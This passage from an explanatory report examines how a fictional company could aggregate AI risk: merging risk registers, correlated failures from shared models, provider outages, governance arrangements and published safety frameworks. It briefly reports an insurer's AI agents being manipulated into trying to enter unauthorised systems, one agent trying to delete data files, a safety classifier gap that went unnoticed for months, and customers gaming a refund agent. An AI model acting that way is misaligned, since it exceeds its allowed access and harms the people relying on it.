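Companies can also combine their teams' judgments without a complicated model, by combining their risk registers. A risk register lists things that could go wrong, with an estimated likelihood and impact, a planned response and an owner for each. The US standards body NIST explains how to combine registers in its IR 8286 series of reports, revised in December 2025. The series is about cybersecurity, but Calder could use the same steps for AI.

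*Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of combining risk registers into three steps. A company first gathers the registers in one place and gives every risk an identifier that leads back to its original entry. It then converts the registers to a common format. Finally, it merges duplicates, investigates disagreements and selects the risks that senior managers need to see. The process ends with an enterprise risk profile, a short list of the most important risks of every kind.

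Converting the registers can bring back the old problems. One of the report's examples turns "high, medium, low" into 1, 2 and 3, so 1 is the worst rating, while Liu and colleagues use 3 for the worst. If Calder merged two such lists without checking which way each scale runs, it would treat one team's most dangerous agents as its safest. The report also allows a company to fill an "exposure" column by multiplying likelihood by impact, which is sound for probabilities and dollars but not for ranks.

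Missing information is another danger. If a team's register lacks a column, the report suggests filling it with a default value, such as "N/A" or "0". But Calder should record an unknown loss as unknown, not as zero, just as it should with unapproved AI use.

Quinn and colleagues do not claim that the method produces a scientific total. Some companies have staff who can combine estimates statistically, while others will have a list of highs and lows and a manager's best judgment. They say that formulas should not replace experience and that managers should still be able to see the original entries. In a companion report, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025), Quinn, Chua and colleagues prefer numerical methods where the data allow them. Their example is a curve showing an organisation with about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. They also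 acknowledge that companies' methods for expressing cybersecurity risk in dollars are often ad hoc.

### One event with three entries, or none

Suppose thieves could break into the supplier of Calder's refund software and copy customer records. The privacy team records this risk as a data breach, the security team as an intrusion, and the procurement team as a supplier failure. Each team puts the chance at 2% a year and the full cost at $3 million. Adding their entries gives an expected annual loss of $180,000, three times the correct figure of $60,000.

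Deleting two of the entries would fix this, but only because each team estimated the full cost. Suppose instead that privacy had counted $1 million in fines, security $1.5 million for the investigation and repairs, and procurement $500,000 for a new supplier. Keeping only the privacy entry would then understate the expected loss, at $20,000. Calder needs one entry for the event, with one probability and all three costs.

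Such duplicates are hard to find because teams word them differently. In the NIST report on combining registers, one team describes an attacker stealing merger plans, another the theft of marketing plans and a third the loss of legal documents. A manager could merge these into one risk of document theft. But the report cautions that thefts of business documents, patient records and employees' financial details may differ in likelihood and impact, so merging too freely can hide a serious risk inside a routine one.

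Gaps are harder to detect than duplicates because there is no entry to compare. Suppose customers discover that phrasing a complaint a certain way makes the refund agent pay every time. Security considers this a mistake in applying the refund policy, since nobody has broken in. Customer service considers it fraud and assumes that security has recorded it. The model risk team leaves the agent out of its register, as the American guidance permits. Even a perfect merger of the three registers would not reveal the risk, because none of them contains it.

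Calder could look for gaps by starting with its deployments instead of its registers. For each combination of the 40 deployments and the five harms in the first table, one team would have to enter an estimate, "unknown", or "not applicable" with a reason. A blank among the 200 entries would show that every team had left the question to another. This check would not catch a harm nobody had imagined or a deployment missing from the inventory.

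### A profile with limits

Instead of a single total, a board could receive a profile, which is a set of separate measures, each with its own limit. Calder's might look like this:

| Harm | Estimate for the year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | $1.4 million expected | $2 million |
| Privacy | 3,000 records exposed | 5,000 records |
| Discrimination | A gap of 6 percentage points in approval rates between equally qualified men and women | 3 points |
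| Physical harm | Unknown | No injury that needs hospital treatment |
| Misuse | 60 successful frauds | 100 frauds |

Calder is within its financial limit, but that does not offset its failure on discrimination. The board can also see that nobody has estimated the risk from the forklifts. In a single dollar total, larger sums could obscure the discrimination failure, and the forklift risk could count as zero.

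Hsu and colleagues take this approach to a single agent. Their Profile includes pass-or-fail safety requirements and is explicitly "not a scalar score". Nagaraj and Lee also keep harms separate and set hard limits. They ask which combinations of safeguards would meet every limit, because safeguards are not interchangeable. Hiring more reviewers may catch more bad payments, but it does not make a payment reversible. The NIST report on integrating cybersecurity includes a sample layout for company boards, with separate financial, reputation and mission profiles for each department.

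A profile needs a measure and a defensible limit for every harm, and the limits must apply to the whole company. If Calder allowed each of its 40 deployments to expose up to 500 records, all of them could pass while the company exposed 20,000. A profile also does not show whether Calder is better off overall when privacy risk falls and fraud risk rises. A board that receives too many measures may overlook an important one.

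### Whether the board needs a single total

The strongest objection to a single total is that it gives false precision about harms that nobody understands well, especially catastrophic ones. Suppose Calder's ordinary AI risks have an expected loss of $2 million a year. Its experts think an agent with access to the payment system could cause a $2 billion loss, but their estimates of the annual chance range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss from this event is therefore between $20,000 and $2 million a year, so including it could barely change the total or double it. A report that gave the total as $2.3 million would not show how much that figure depends on one guess.

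More data may not help much. Nagaraj and Lee point out that harmful actions by agents are rare and that attackers adapt to defences, so past frequencies are a poor guide. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave estimating real ones as an open problem.

The best reply is that boards have to trade risks off anyway. If Calder has $500,000 to spend on safeguards, it might be able to prevent either the exposure of 5,000 records or 50 unfair rejections. A board that chooses to prevent the rejections has treated each one as at least as bad as 100 exposed records, whether or not anybody writes this down. Writing the exchange rate down makes it easier to challenge and makes it harder for the board to use one rate in March and another in June. Quinn and colleagues note that companies often translate dissimilar risks into money so that executives can compare the costs and benefits of different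 responses.

This is a good argument for stating exchange rates when a decision requires them, but it does not show that a board needs one figure for all AI risk. To divide a budget between privacy and hiring, Calder has to compare only the harms each option would prevent, without putting a value on every possible injury and fraud. A profile with a dollar total for financial losses and a stated rate for each real trade-off would serve the board better than a single figure.

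Catastrophic harms need a different kind of limit. A rule that the chance of a $2 billion loss must stay below 1 in 10,000 would rely on the same uncertain estimates as the total. Calder could instead limit what the agent can do, for example by making it technically impossible to move more than $10,000 a day. Engineers can test that limit without knowing how often the agent would try to exceed it. For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee go further and conclude that only prevention works, assuming a reviewer cannot stop the action before it takes effect.

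Financial losses are the part of the profile most like a bank's accounts, and Calder can add up the expected losses from all its deployments. Its loss in a bad year is harder to calculate because it also depends on how many deployments could fail at once, and 24 of the 40 call the same language model.

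## Shared models and failures that happen together

The 24 Calder deployments that call the same hosted language model would all stop at about the same time if the model's host went offline. On an ordinary day they look like separate risks because they have different owners, purposes and permissions.

When several deployments depend on the same component, that dependence is a concentration. If the component fails and several deployments fail with it, that is a common-cause failure. A concentration is easy to overlook because a company can have one for years without a common-cause failure.

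### What deployments share

A model is only one of the things that can sit beneath many deployments.

| What the deployments share | An example of a fault | The effect at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | An update makes the model worse at following written policies | 24 deployments get worse on the same day |
| A vendor | The vendor's sign-in system fails | Deployments stop even if they use different models from that vendor |
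| A credential template, the standard permissions that engineers copy for each new agent | The template lets agents change customer accounts that they should only read | Every agent built from the template has the same excess access |
| A tool catalogue, the list of tools that agents can call | A new version of the payment tool reads cents as dollars | Every agent that uses the tool pays out 100 times too much |

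A platform like the one Calder's employees used to build 300 agents belongs on the same list. The credential fault may be the hardest to notice, because nothing stops working until somebody misuses the access.

Concentration is different from the size of a single exposure. Calder's store-card model is a large exposure because it could unfairly reject thousands of applicants, but its failure would leave the other 39 deployments running. The 24 deployments on the hosted model could each be a small exposure and still add up to a serious loss if they failed together.

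It also differs from contagion, in which one failure causes the next. Suppose a fraud-checking agent marks a batch of false complaints as genuine. The refund agent pays them, and a stock-ordering agent then cancels orders because it expects the goods back. Calder could break this chain by making the refund agent check each complaint itself. That check would not help against a fault in the hosted model, which can make deployments fail together even if they exchange nothing. Nagaraj and Lee find, in a mathematical model of a fleet of agents, that dividing the agents into separate groups limits contagion but does not reduce the loss from a fault they all share.

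### The arithmetic of 24 deployments

Suppose each of the 24 deployments has a 2% chance of failing in any quarter. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. The chance that all 24 fail is 0.02²⁴, which is practically zero.

Now suppose half of the 2% comes from a shared fault that stops all 24 deployments in 1% of quarters. In the other 99%, each deployment fails independently with a probability of about 1.01%, which keeps its overall chance of failing at 2%.

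| In one quarter | Independent failures | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given deployment fails | 2% | 2% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 38% | 22% |
| Chance that all 24 fail | Practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the number of failures varies around its average, is the square root of the variance:

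Variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of deployments, *p* is the chance that each one fails, and *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between the failures of two deployments. *ρ* is 0 when failures are uncorrelated and 1 when the two deployments always fail together. The part before the square brackets is the variance if failures are independent, 24 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.47. The part in brackets is the factor by which correlation multiplies that variance.

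With the shared fault, the chance that two given deployments both fail is about 1.01%, compared with 0.04% if they were independent. This gives *ρ* = (0.0101 − 0.0004) / (0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.495. The term in brackets is then 1 + 23 × 0.495, or about 12.4, so the variance rises from 0.47 to 5.8.

An owner who watched only one deployment could not tell the two cases apart, and a board that counted incidents would probably prefer the more dangerous one. Over three years, Calder would expect about six failures if they were independent. With the shared fault, there would be an 89% chance (0.99¹²) that the fault never appeared in that time, and Calder would then expect only about three failures. If Calder had moved its deployments from several models to one, the board might take the lower count as proof that the move had made the company safer.

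The difference appears in the tail measures from the previous section. If each failure costs $100,000, the expected loss is $48,000 a quarter in both cases, but the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of quarters rises from about $310,000 to $2.4 million.

Adding deployments does not reduce the risk from the shared fault. If deployments failed independently, increasing their number from 24 to 1,000 would cut the standard deviation of the share that fails from 2.9 percentage points to 0.4. With the shared fault, it would drop only from 10.1 to 9.9. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that the expected shortfall from a shared model cannot fall below a certain minimum, however large the fleet grows.

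The 1% is invented. A fault with a 1% chance each quarter occurs on average once in 25 years, so Calder could not learn the real figure from its own records and has to look at evidence from elsewhere.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Calder could spread its deployments over several models, but this protects it from shared errors only if the models make errors in different cases. Researchers have found that models often make errors in the same cases.

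*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers knew of no public link between one model from Google and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, so buying both would have added almost no variety.

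The 60% is not the *ρ* in the formula, because it describes which mistake two models make once both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured joint errors directly. They had 15 open models judge the same claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint rate is

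*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the joint failure rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the models' internal activity was read in another way.

The formula explains why. Suppose Calder has two models check complaints, and each misses 20% of the fraudulent ones. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models so that each misses 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

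Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Calder could ask both models whether a customer is owed a refund and, separately, whether the customer is not owed one. If both models say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. The test misses cases in which the two models are wrong but consistent, which are common in models trained to avoid contradictions.

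Larger panels of checkers add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors, *φ*, was 0.39. *k* judges are equivalent to *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*] independent votes, which is about 2.2 votes for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. However, a third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

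Even an accurate *ρ* does not determine how often everything fails at once. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. The three never all fail together if the only possible outcomes are no failures or exactly two, but they all fail together a quarter of the time if the only possible outcomes are exactly one failure or three.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.1% to 2.3% implied by the correlations between pairs of models. Because there were only 17 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were ten that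 no model got right. Calder's agents mostly write their own answers, so multiple-choice tests may make them look more varied than they are.

In all these studies, different models answered the same questions. Calder's 24 deployments use one model for different tasks, so a misreading of the refund policy need not affect job advertisements. The studies give good reason to doubt that a second model would catch the first one's mistakes, but they do not supply a value of *ρ* for Calder.

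### Outages at AI providers

Outages are more direct evidence of common-cause failure. According to OpenAI, a routine daily update late on June 9, 2025 restarted a network program on the servers that run its models. The program conflicted with another one, and many servers lost their connections. At worst, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25% of requests to the service that other companies' software uses. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because the engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly.

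The failure spread to OpenAI's customers. One of them, the software company Prepr, kept a notice about its disrupted AI features open for almost 20 hours, according to Pingoru's *Prepr incident* (2025). Prepr closed the notice about ten hours after OpenAI recovered, so its features may have been working again well before then.

A 25% error rate is milder than the fault in Calder's example, which stops everything, but an agent may need many requests to finish one task. If the refund agent makes ten requests for each case, and each has an independent 25% chance of failing, it would complete only about 6% of its cases (0.75¹⁰). If it could try each request up to three times, it would complete about 85%. The same outage can therefore affect two deployments of the same model very differently, depending on how many requests each task needs and whether failed requests are retried.

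Backups can share a fault too. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage in which maintenance made both copies of a database fail at once. OpenAI's services relied on the database to check who was signing in, and 75% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak.

Using several models from one vendor gives limited protection against outages. On November 23, 2026, requests to at least five of Anthropic's models produced errors at once, according to outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026). Two months earlier, the company's chat service, coding tool and API failed together. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) shows that engineers brought the original errors under control in 36 minutes, but a second fault then stopped many users from signing in. At Microsoft, infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model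 services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). Switching to another model on the same infrastructure would not help with such incidents.

A shared fault that lowers quality without stopping the service may go unnoticed. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

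Calder could detect such a fault sooner by combining its teams' figures. Suppose each of the 24 deployments normally receives about 20 complaints a week, and a fault in the model raises this to 24 complaints at each. No single owner would be alarmed, because random variation often moves the number by four or five. But the company's total would rise from 480 to 576, and random variation usually moves that total by only about 22.

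Outages may also be becoming more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites an analysis by Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which user reports about a service exceeded ten times the usual number. Across four major AI apps, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and 39 of the 51 involved Claude. Because the count is based on user reports rather than hours of lost service, growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise.

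### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

Past outages don't show what would happen if attackers took control of a vendor that most banks relied on. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates such an attack using 60 invented vendors and 220 invented banks, 194 of which use the largest vendor.

Each run starts with one compromised vendor. At every step, the attack has a 10% chance of spreading from a compromised vendor to any other vendor that shares a bank with it, and each compromised vendor has an 18% chance of recovering. Compromised vendors can impair the banks they serve, and badly impaired banks pass losses on to other banks.

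| Vendors attacked | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical | 128 | $1.6 trillion |
| One of middling importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One of the least critical | 12 | Close to zero |
| Ten of the least critical at once | 27 | Close to zero |

One attack on a critical vendor did far more damage than ten simultaneous attacks on minor ones. The damage increased when vendors took twice as long to fix the fault; an attack on a critical vendor then impaired 152 banks and cost $2.3 trillion on average.

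These results follow from Leytes's assumptions, including that 88% of the banks depend on one vendor. They do not measure how exposed real banks are, and Leytes warns against treating any of the figures as a forecast. The simulation also mixes common-cause failure with contagion. An attack on a critical vendor compromised an average of 43 of the 60 vendors at its peak, because it could spread between vendors that shared a customer. Leytes acknowledges that a real attack would spread through shared software or sign-in systems instead. Running the simulation without spread between vendors would give a better idea of the damage that dependence on a single vendor could cause.

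### When one model is the better choice

Using one model also has advantages. Calder can test a single model more thoroughly than three, and its staff can learn where that model tends to go wrong. When somebody finds a fault, one correction can reach all 24 deployments.

The accuracy studies also give some support to using the best available model everywhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Kohli similarly found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel of nine. In one of Chen's tests, using different models helped when they were about equally good, but the gain over repeated answers from the best model averaged only 2.7 percentage points.

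*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that people can be worse off overall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative. This happens because the algorithm's errors fall on the same cases everywhere.

Hiring is the usual example. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants, using real CVs and job descriptions. If the employers' choices were random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the exclusion may not all be unfair. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systematic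 exclusion.

For a single company, the choice depends largely on the cost of many deployments failing at once. Suppose each failure costs Calder $100,000, and employees can do the work of up to ten deployments by hand. If more than ten fail together, Calder loses another $5 million. With one model, the expected cost is $48,000 from individual failures plus 1% of $5 million, or $98,000 a quarter.

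Calder could instead put eight deployments on each of three models, each with its own 1% chance of a fault that stops all eight. If thinner testing raises each deployment's overall chance of failing from 2% to 3%, individual failures would cost $72,000 a quarter. The chance of two or more models failing in the same quarter would be 0.03%, which adds about $1,500. Three models would be cheaper, at about $73,500, even though Calder would have 50% more failures.

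If Calder could cope better with a general failure, so that losing more than ten deployments cost less than about $2.5 million extra, one model would be cheaper. That threshold would rise to about $4.9 million if half of each model's 1% came from something all three shared, such as a cloud host. A company that spreads its deployments across models without checking what the models share could pay for the extra failures and get much less protection than it expects.

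Using one model is therefore sensible when it is clearly more reliable, people can take over the work, and the company can reverse the model's mistakes. The case is weaker for agents that can do irreversible harm. It is also weaker where attackers are involved, because one successful trick may work on all 24 deployments. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more agents use it, if the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents but the effort required does not. The 1% would then rise as Calder added deployments.

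Calder can also keep one model and still reduce the chance that all its deployments fail at once. If the host lets customers choose when to update, Calder could move two minor deployments to a new version first and the other 22 a week later. After its 2025 outage, OpenAI made a similar change by turning off automatic daily updates on the affected type of server. For a few critical tasks, Calder could keep a tested backup from another vendor or, as Notebookcheck (2026) suggests for ordinary users, a smaller model on its own hardware. The smaller model would be less capable but would keep working while the provider was unreachable.

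None of the 24 owners can make these choices alone. The owner of the refund agent knows how often it fails and what each failure costs, but not how many other deployments would need the same employees on the same afternoon.

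## Who answers for the whole picture

Each of the 24 deployment owners at Calder plans to have spare employees do the work by hand if the hosted language model stops working, until it comes back. The plans all rely on the same spare employees, who can cover ten deployments. Any one plan would work if a single deployment failed, but if all 24 failed together, 14 would have nobody to do the work.

The privacy and security teams have read some of these plans and found nothing wrong, since doing the work by hand exposes no extra data and opens no system to attackers. Nobody has added up how many employees the plans would require together, because no one at Calder is responsible for doing that.

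### Three duties

When people say that somebody is "responsible for AI", they may mean any of three duties.

| Duty | What the person must know | Who has it at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a deployment | What the system may do, how often it fails and how to switch it off | A business department, such as customer service for the refund agent |
| Owning a type of risk | Which rules apply to, for example, personal data, and which deployments break them | Privacy, security, legal and the other oversight functions |
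| Owning the total | How much Calder could lose overall, what its deployments share, and what the figures leave out | Nobody |

Companies can easily confuse the last two. In the ownership surveys, many respondents named the privacy or legal team as primarily responsible for AI. Such a team may have the title without the records or authority to add up the company's AI risk.

Each function keeps responsibility for its own risks. Customer service would still answer for a wrong refund, and the privacy team for a misuse of personal data. The owner of the total has to combine their figures, state the gaps, compare the total with the risk the board has agreed to accept, and tell the board when the total is too high. The board has final responsibility, but directors who meet every two months cannot compile the figures themselves.

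A company can check whether anyone has this duty by asking who would be at fault if the total were wrong. At Calder, the finance director would blame the technology department, which would blame procurement for not recording which model a supplier's product uses. Procurement's staff would correctly reply that they were never asked to record it.

### Four ways to assign the total

| Arrangement | How information reaches the board | Who can stop a deployment | How it is likely to fail |
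|---|---|---|---|
| Central risk function | One team collects the records, and its head reports to the board | The head of the team, if the board has granted that power | The team loses touch with the work, and reviews pile up |
| Committee of existing functions | The chair summarises what members bring | The committee when it meets, or a member within that member's own field | Members cover their own areas, and nobody prepares a total |
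| Chief AI officer | The officer reports to the chief executive, who reports to the board | The officer, who may also have a target for getting AI into use | Promoting AI crowds out reporting its risks |
| Federated model with common data rules | Each function keeps its own records in a shared form, and a small team combines them | The owner or function concerned, or the small team if several deployments share a fault | Functions drift from the rules, and the total goes wrong unnoticed |

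The last column is a prediction based on what each party knows and stands to gain. Evidence on the results of these arrangements is as thin as it is for the three lines, and most published accounts of them are companies' descriptions of themselves.

One fault shows how they differ. A new version of Calder's payment tool starts reading cents as dollars, so a refund of $1.50 becomes $150, still under the refund agent's $200 cap. Three agents in three departments use the tool. Each pays about 50 such refunds a day, so each overpays by about $7,425 a day. A customer-service employee notices, and the department switches off its agent, but nobody there knows about the other two.

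A central risk function with a list of shared tools could stop the other two agents before lunch if the employee knew whom to call. A committee that next met on Thursday of the following week would take nine days to stop them, and they would overpay $133,650 in the meantime. An emergency meeting would be quicker, but someone would first have to realise that the fault extended beyond customer service.

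A chief AI officer could order all three agents shut down at once, but might hesitate if the board had asked for 60 deployments by year-end and the payment agents were the programme's best publicity. Under the federated model, customer service could search the shared records for the tool and warn the other two departments directly. The search would miss a department that had entered the tool under a different name.

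The power to stop a deployment matters as much as the information. Calder could let an owner stop its own deployment at any time, let an oversight function stop any deployment that breached the function's rules, and let the owner of the total stop a group of deployments that shared a fault. Whoever stopped a deployment would have to agree before it restarted. These powers need care, because stopping the refund agent could delay up to 1,000 customers' cases a day, and stopping everything on the hosted model would cause the shortage of employees that the 24 plans overlook.

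### The Financial Stability Board's practices

International guidance for financial firms leaves the choice of arrangement open. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), put twelve practices out for consultation. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its practices are not binding. Eight concern the life of a single AI use, from selection to monitoring. The other four concern the whole organisation:

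1. The board and senior managers align AI with the firm's strategy and its appetite for risk.
2. The firm defines who is responsible for what.
3. The firm brings AI into its existing risk management and documents where it uses AI.
4. The firm keeps adapting its oversight as AI changes.

Under the first practice, the board chooses and receives the information it needs to judge the firm's approach. The FSB lists business plans, risk and performance reports, failures and the response to them, and audit reports. It adds optional measures of adoption, such as time saved and the number of staff using the tools. Time saved is much easier to count than a harm that has not happened yet, so a board would have to keep adoption figures from filling the report. Boards can also set limits in advance, for example by prohibiting fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

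The second practice comes closest to making someone responsible for the total risk. In an example based on the three lines of defence, the FSB says that second-line functions "may maintain an organisation-wide view of AI-related risks". But "may" makes this optional, and the plural "functions" allows the view to be split between teams. Calder's privacy team could track privacy risk across the company while its security team did the same for security risk, and Calder would still have no view of the total. The FSB also wants functions to meet regularly and use consistent methods for assessing and reporting AI risks, which would make their views easier to combine.

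The third practice would help Calder more. The FSB wants firms to record which other models, systems and outside providers each AI use depends on. Some large international banks already keep a central inventory in dedicated software that can identify links between models, while some banks that use less AI keep theirs in spreadsheets. When several uses share one agent, some banks also keep a separate record of that agent's permitted uses and known risks, and the more advanced banks certify it for use within set limits. With records like these, Calder's staff could have found the 24 deployments on one model in an afternoon.

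The FSB describes centralised, decentralised and hybrid structures without preferring any. Centralised structures give consistent standards, while decentralised ones give business units more flexibility and make better use of their specialist knowledge. One case study, of an unnamed G-SIB, supports centralisation. The bank began with research, moved on to practical uses, and put AI into tools that tens of thousands of employees use. It then found that decentralised development had limits and created a central AI group reporting to the chief executive.

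The case is weak evidence for centralising oversight. The bank's group sets priorities and acts as an "enterprise accelerator", but also makes sure that business lines apply risk, security and compliance standards consistently. It therefore has the same mixed incentives as a chief AI officer with a deployment target. Elsewhere in the document, the FSB calls it essential that risk management and audit stay separate from development teams. The bank may well have an independent team that checks the group, but the case study does not mention one. It also gives no figures on failures before or after the change.

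The FSB published the final version on October 15, 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it still has twelve voluntary practices, in groups of four and eight. The revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Under the second practice, as DIGIT summarises it, firms should still establish clear responsibilities and structures, but no particular arrangement is required.

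In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon expect supervisors to draw on the practices even though they are voluntary, and advise firms to keep a central AI inventory. They wrote for the law firm Skadden, which sells advice on such matters. But a supervisor who followed the text closely could judge a bank's documentation excellent without asking who would be at fault if the bank's estimate of its total AI risk were wrong.

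### What AI developers promise

For the companies that build the most advanced models, the worst risks include helping someone make a biological weapon or losing control of an AI system. Somebody has to judge whether the company as a whole is keeping those risks acceptable. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

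In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

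The median score for risk governance, meaning who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks, was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the widest in the study. Developers could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting practices their peers already use. The equivalent gap for analysing and evaluating risk was only 22 points, because even the best practices there were weak.

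Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an outsider could not tell who was able to stop a deployment.

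These scores measure what companies had put in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. A developer with a powerful chief risk officer could score zero if it didn't mention the post. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a member of the same team, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently.

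Some of the scores are also out of date. A new version of Anthropic's policy, for example, took effect in July 2026. The frameworks mostly cover a few categories of catastrophe chosen in advance, so even a perfect score would not mean that anyone at the company was assessing those risks together with privacy breaches, discrimination and failures of the company's own office software.

### Anthropic's risk report

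Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in addition to a framework. The second report appeared on August 14, 2026 and is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company disclosed in it a model more capable than any it had released, which no customer could have listed in an inventory.

Anthropic rates several dangers separately, so its report is closer to a set of ratings than to a single total. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists four dangers and notes that two had worsened since the first report in February, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low".

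Anthropic also revised its view of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months and must have opened well before the February report, so that report's rating was too favourable. This is again the problem with net exposure, because the people compiling a company-wide view subtract the protection they believe they have, which may be more than they actually have.

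The section on automated research drew the most scrutiny. If AI speeds up building better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI.

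According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that Anthropic's research had sped up significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version sounded less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read both versions. Using figures from the private one, it calculated that a leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration,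 and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it omitted the uncertainty around the estimate, which matters most when an estimate is close to a threshold. A board can lose information in the same way if its summary states only which side of a limit each risk is on. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

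### What outside reviewers can correct

METR had already found a gap in its first review, in the spring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the February report overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research. METR reviewed the report twice, once as it stood on April 27 and once with the changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). A company that puts its whole assessment in one document gives a reviewer something definite to object to, which Calder's four lists do not.

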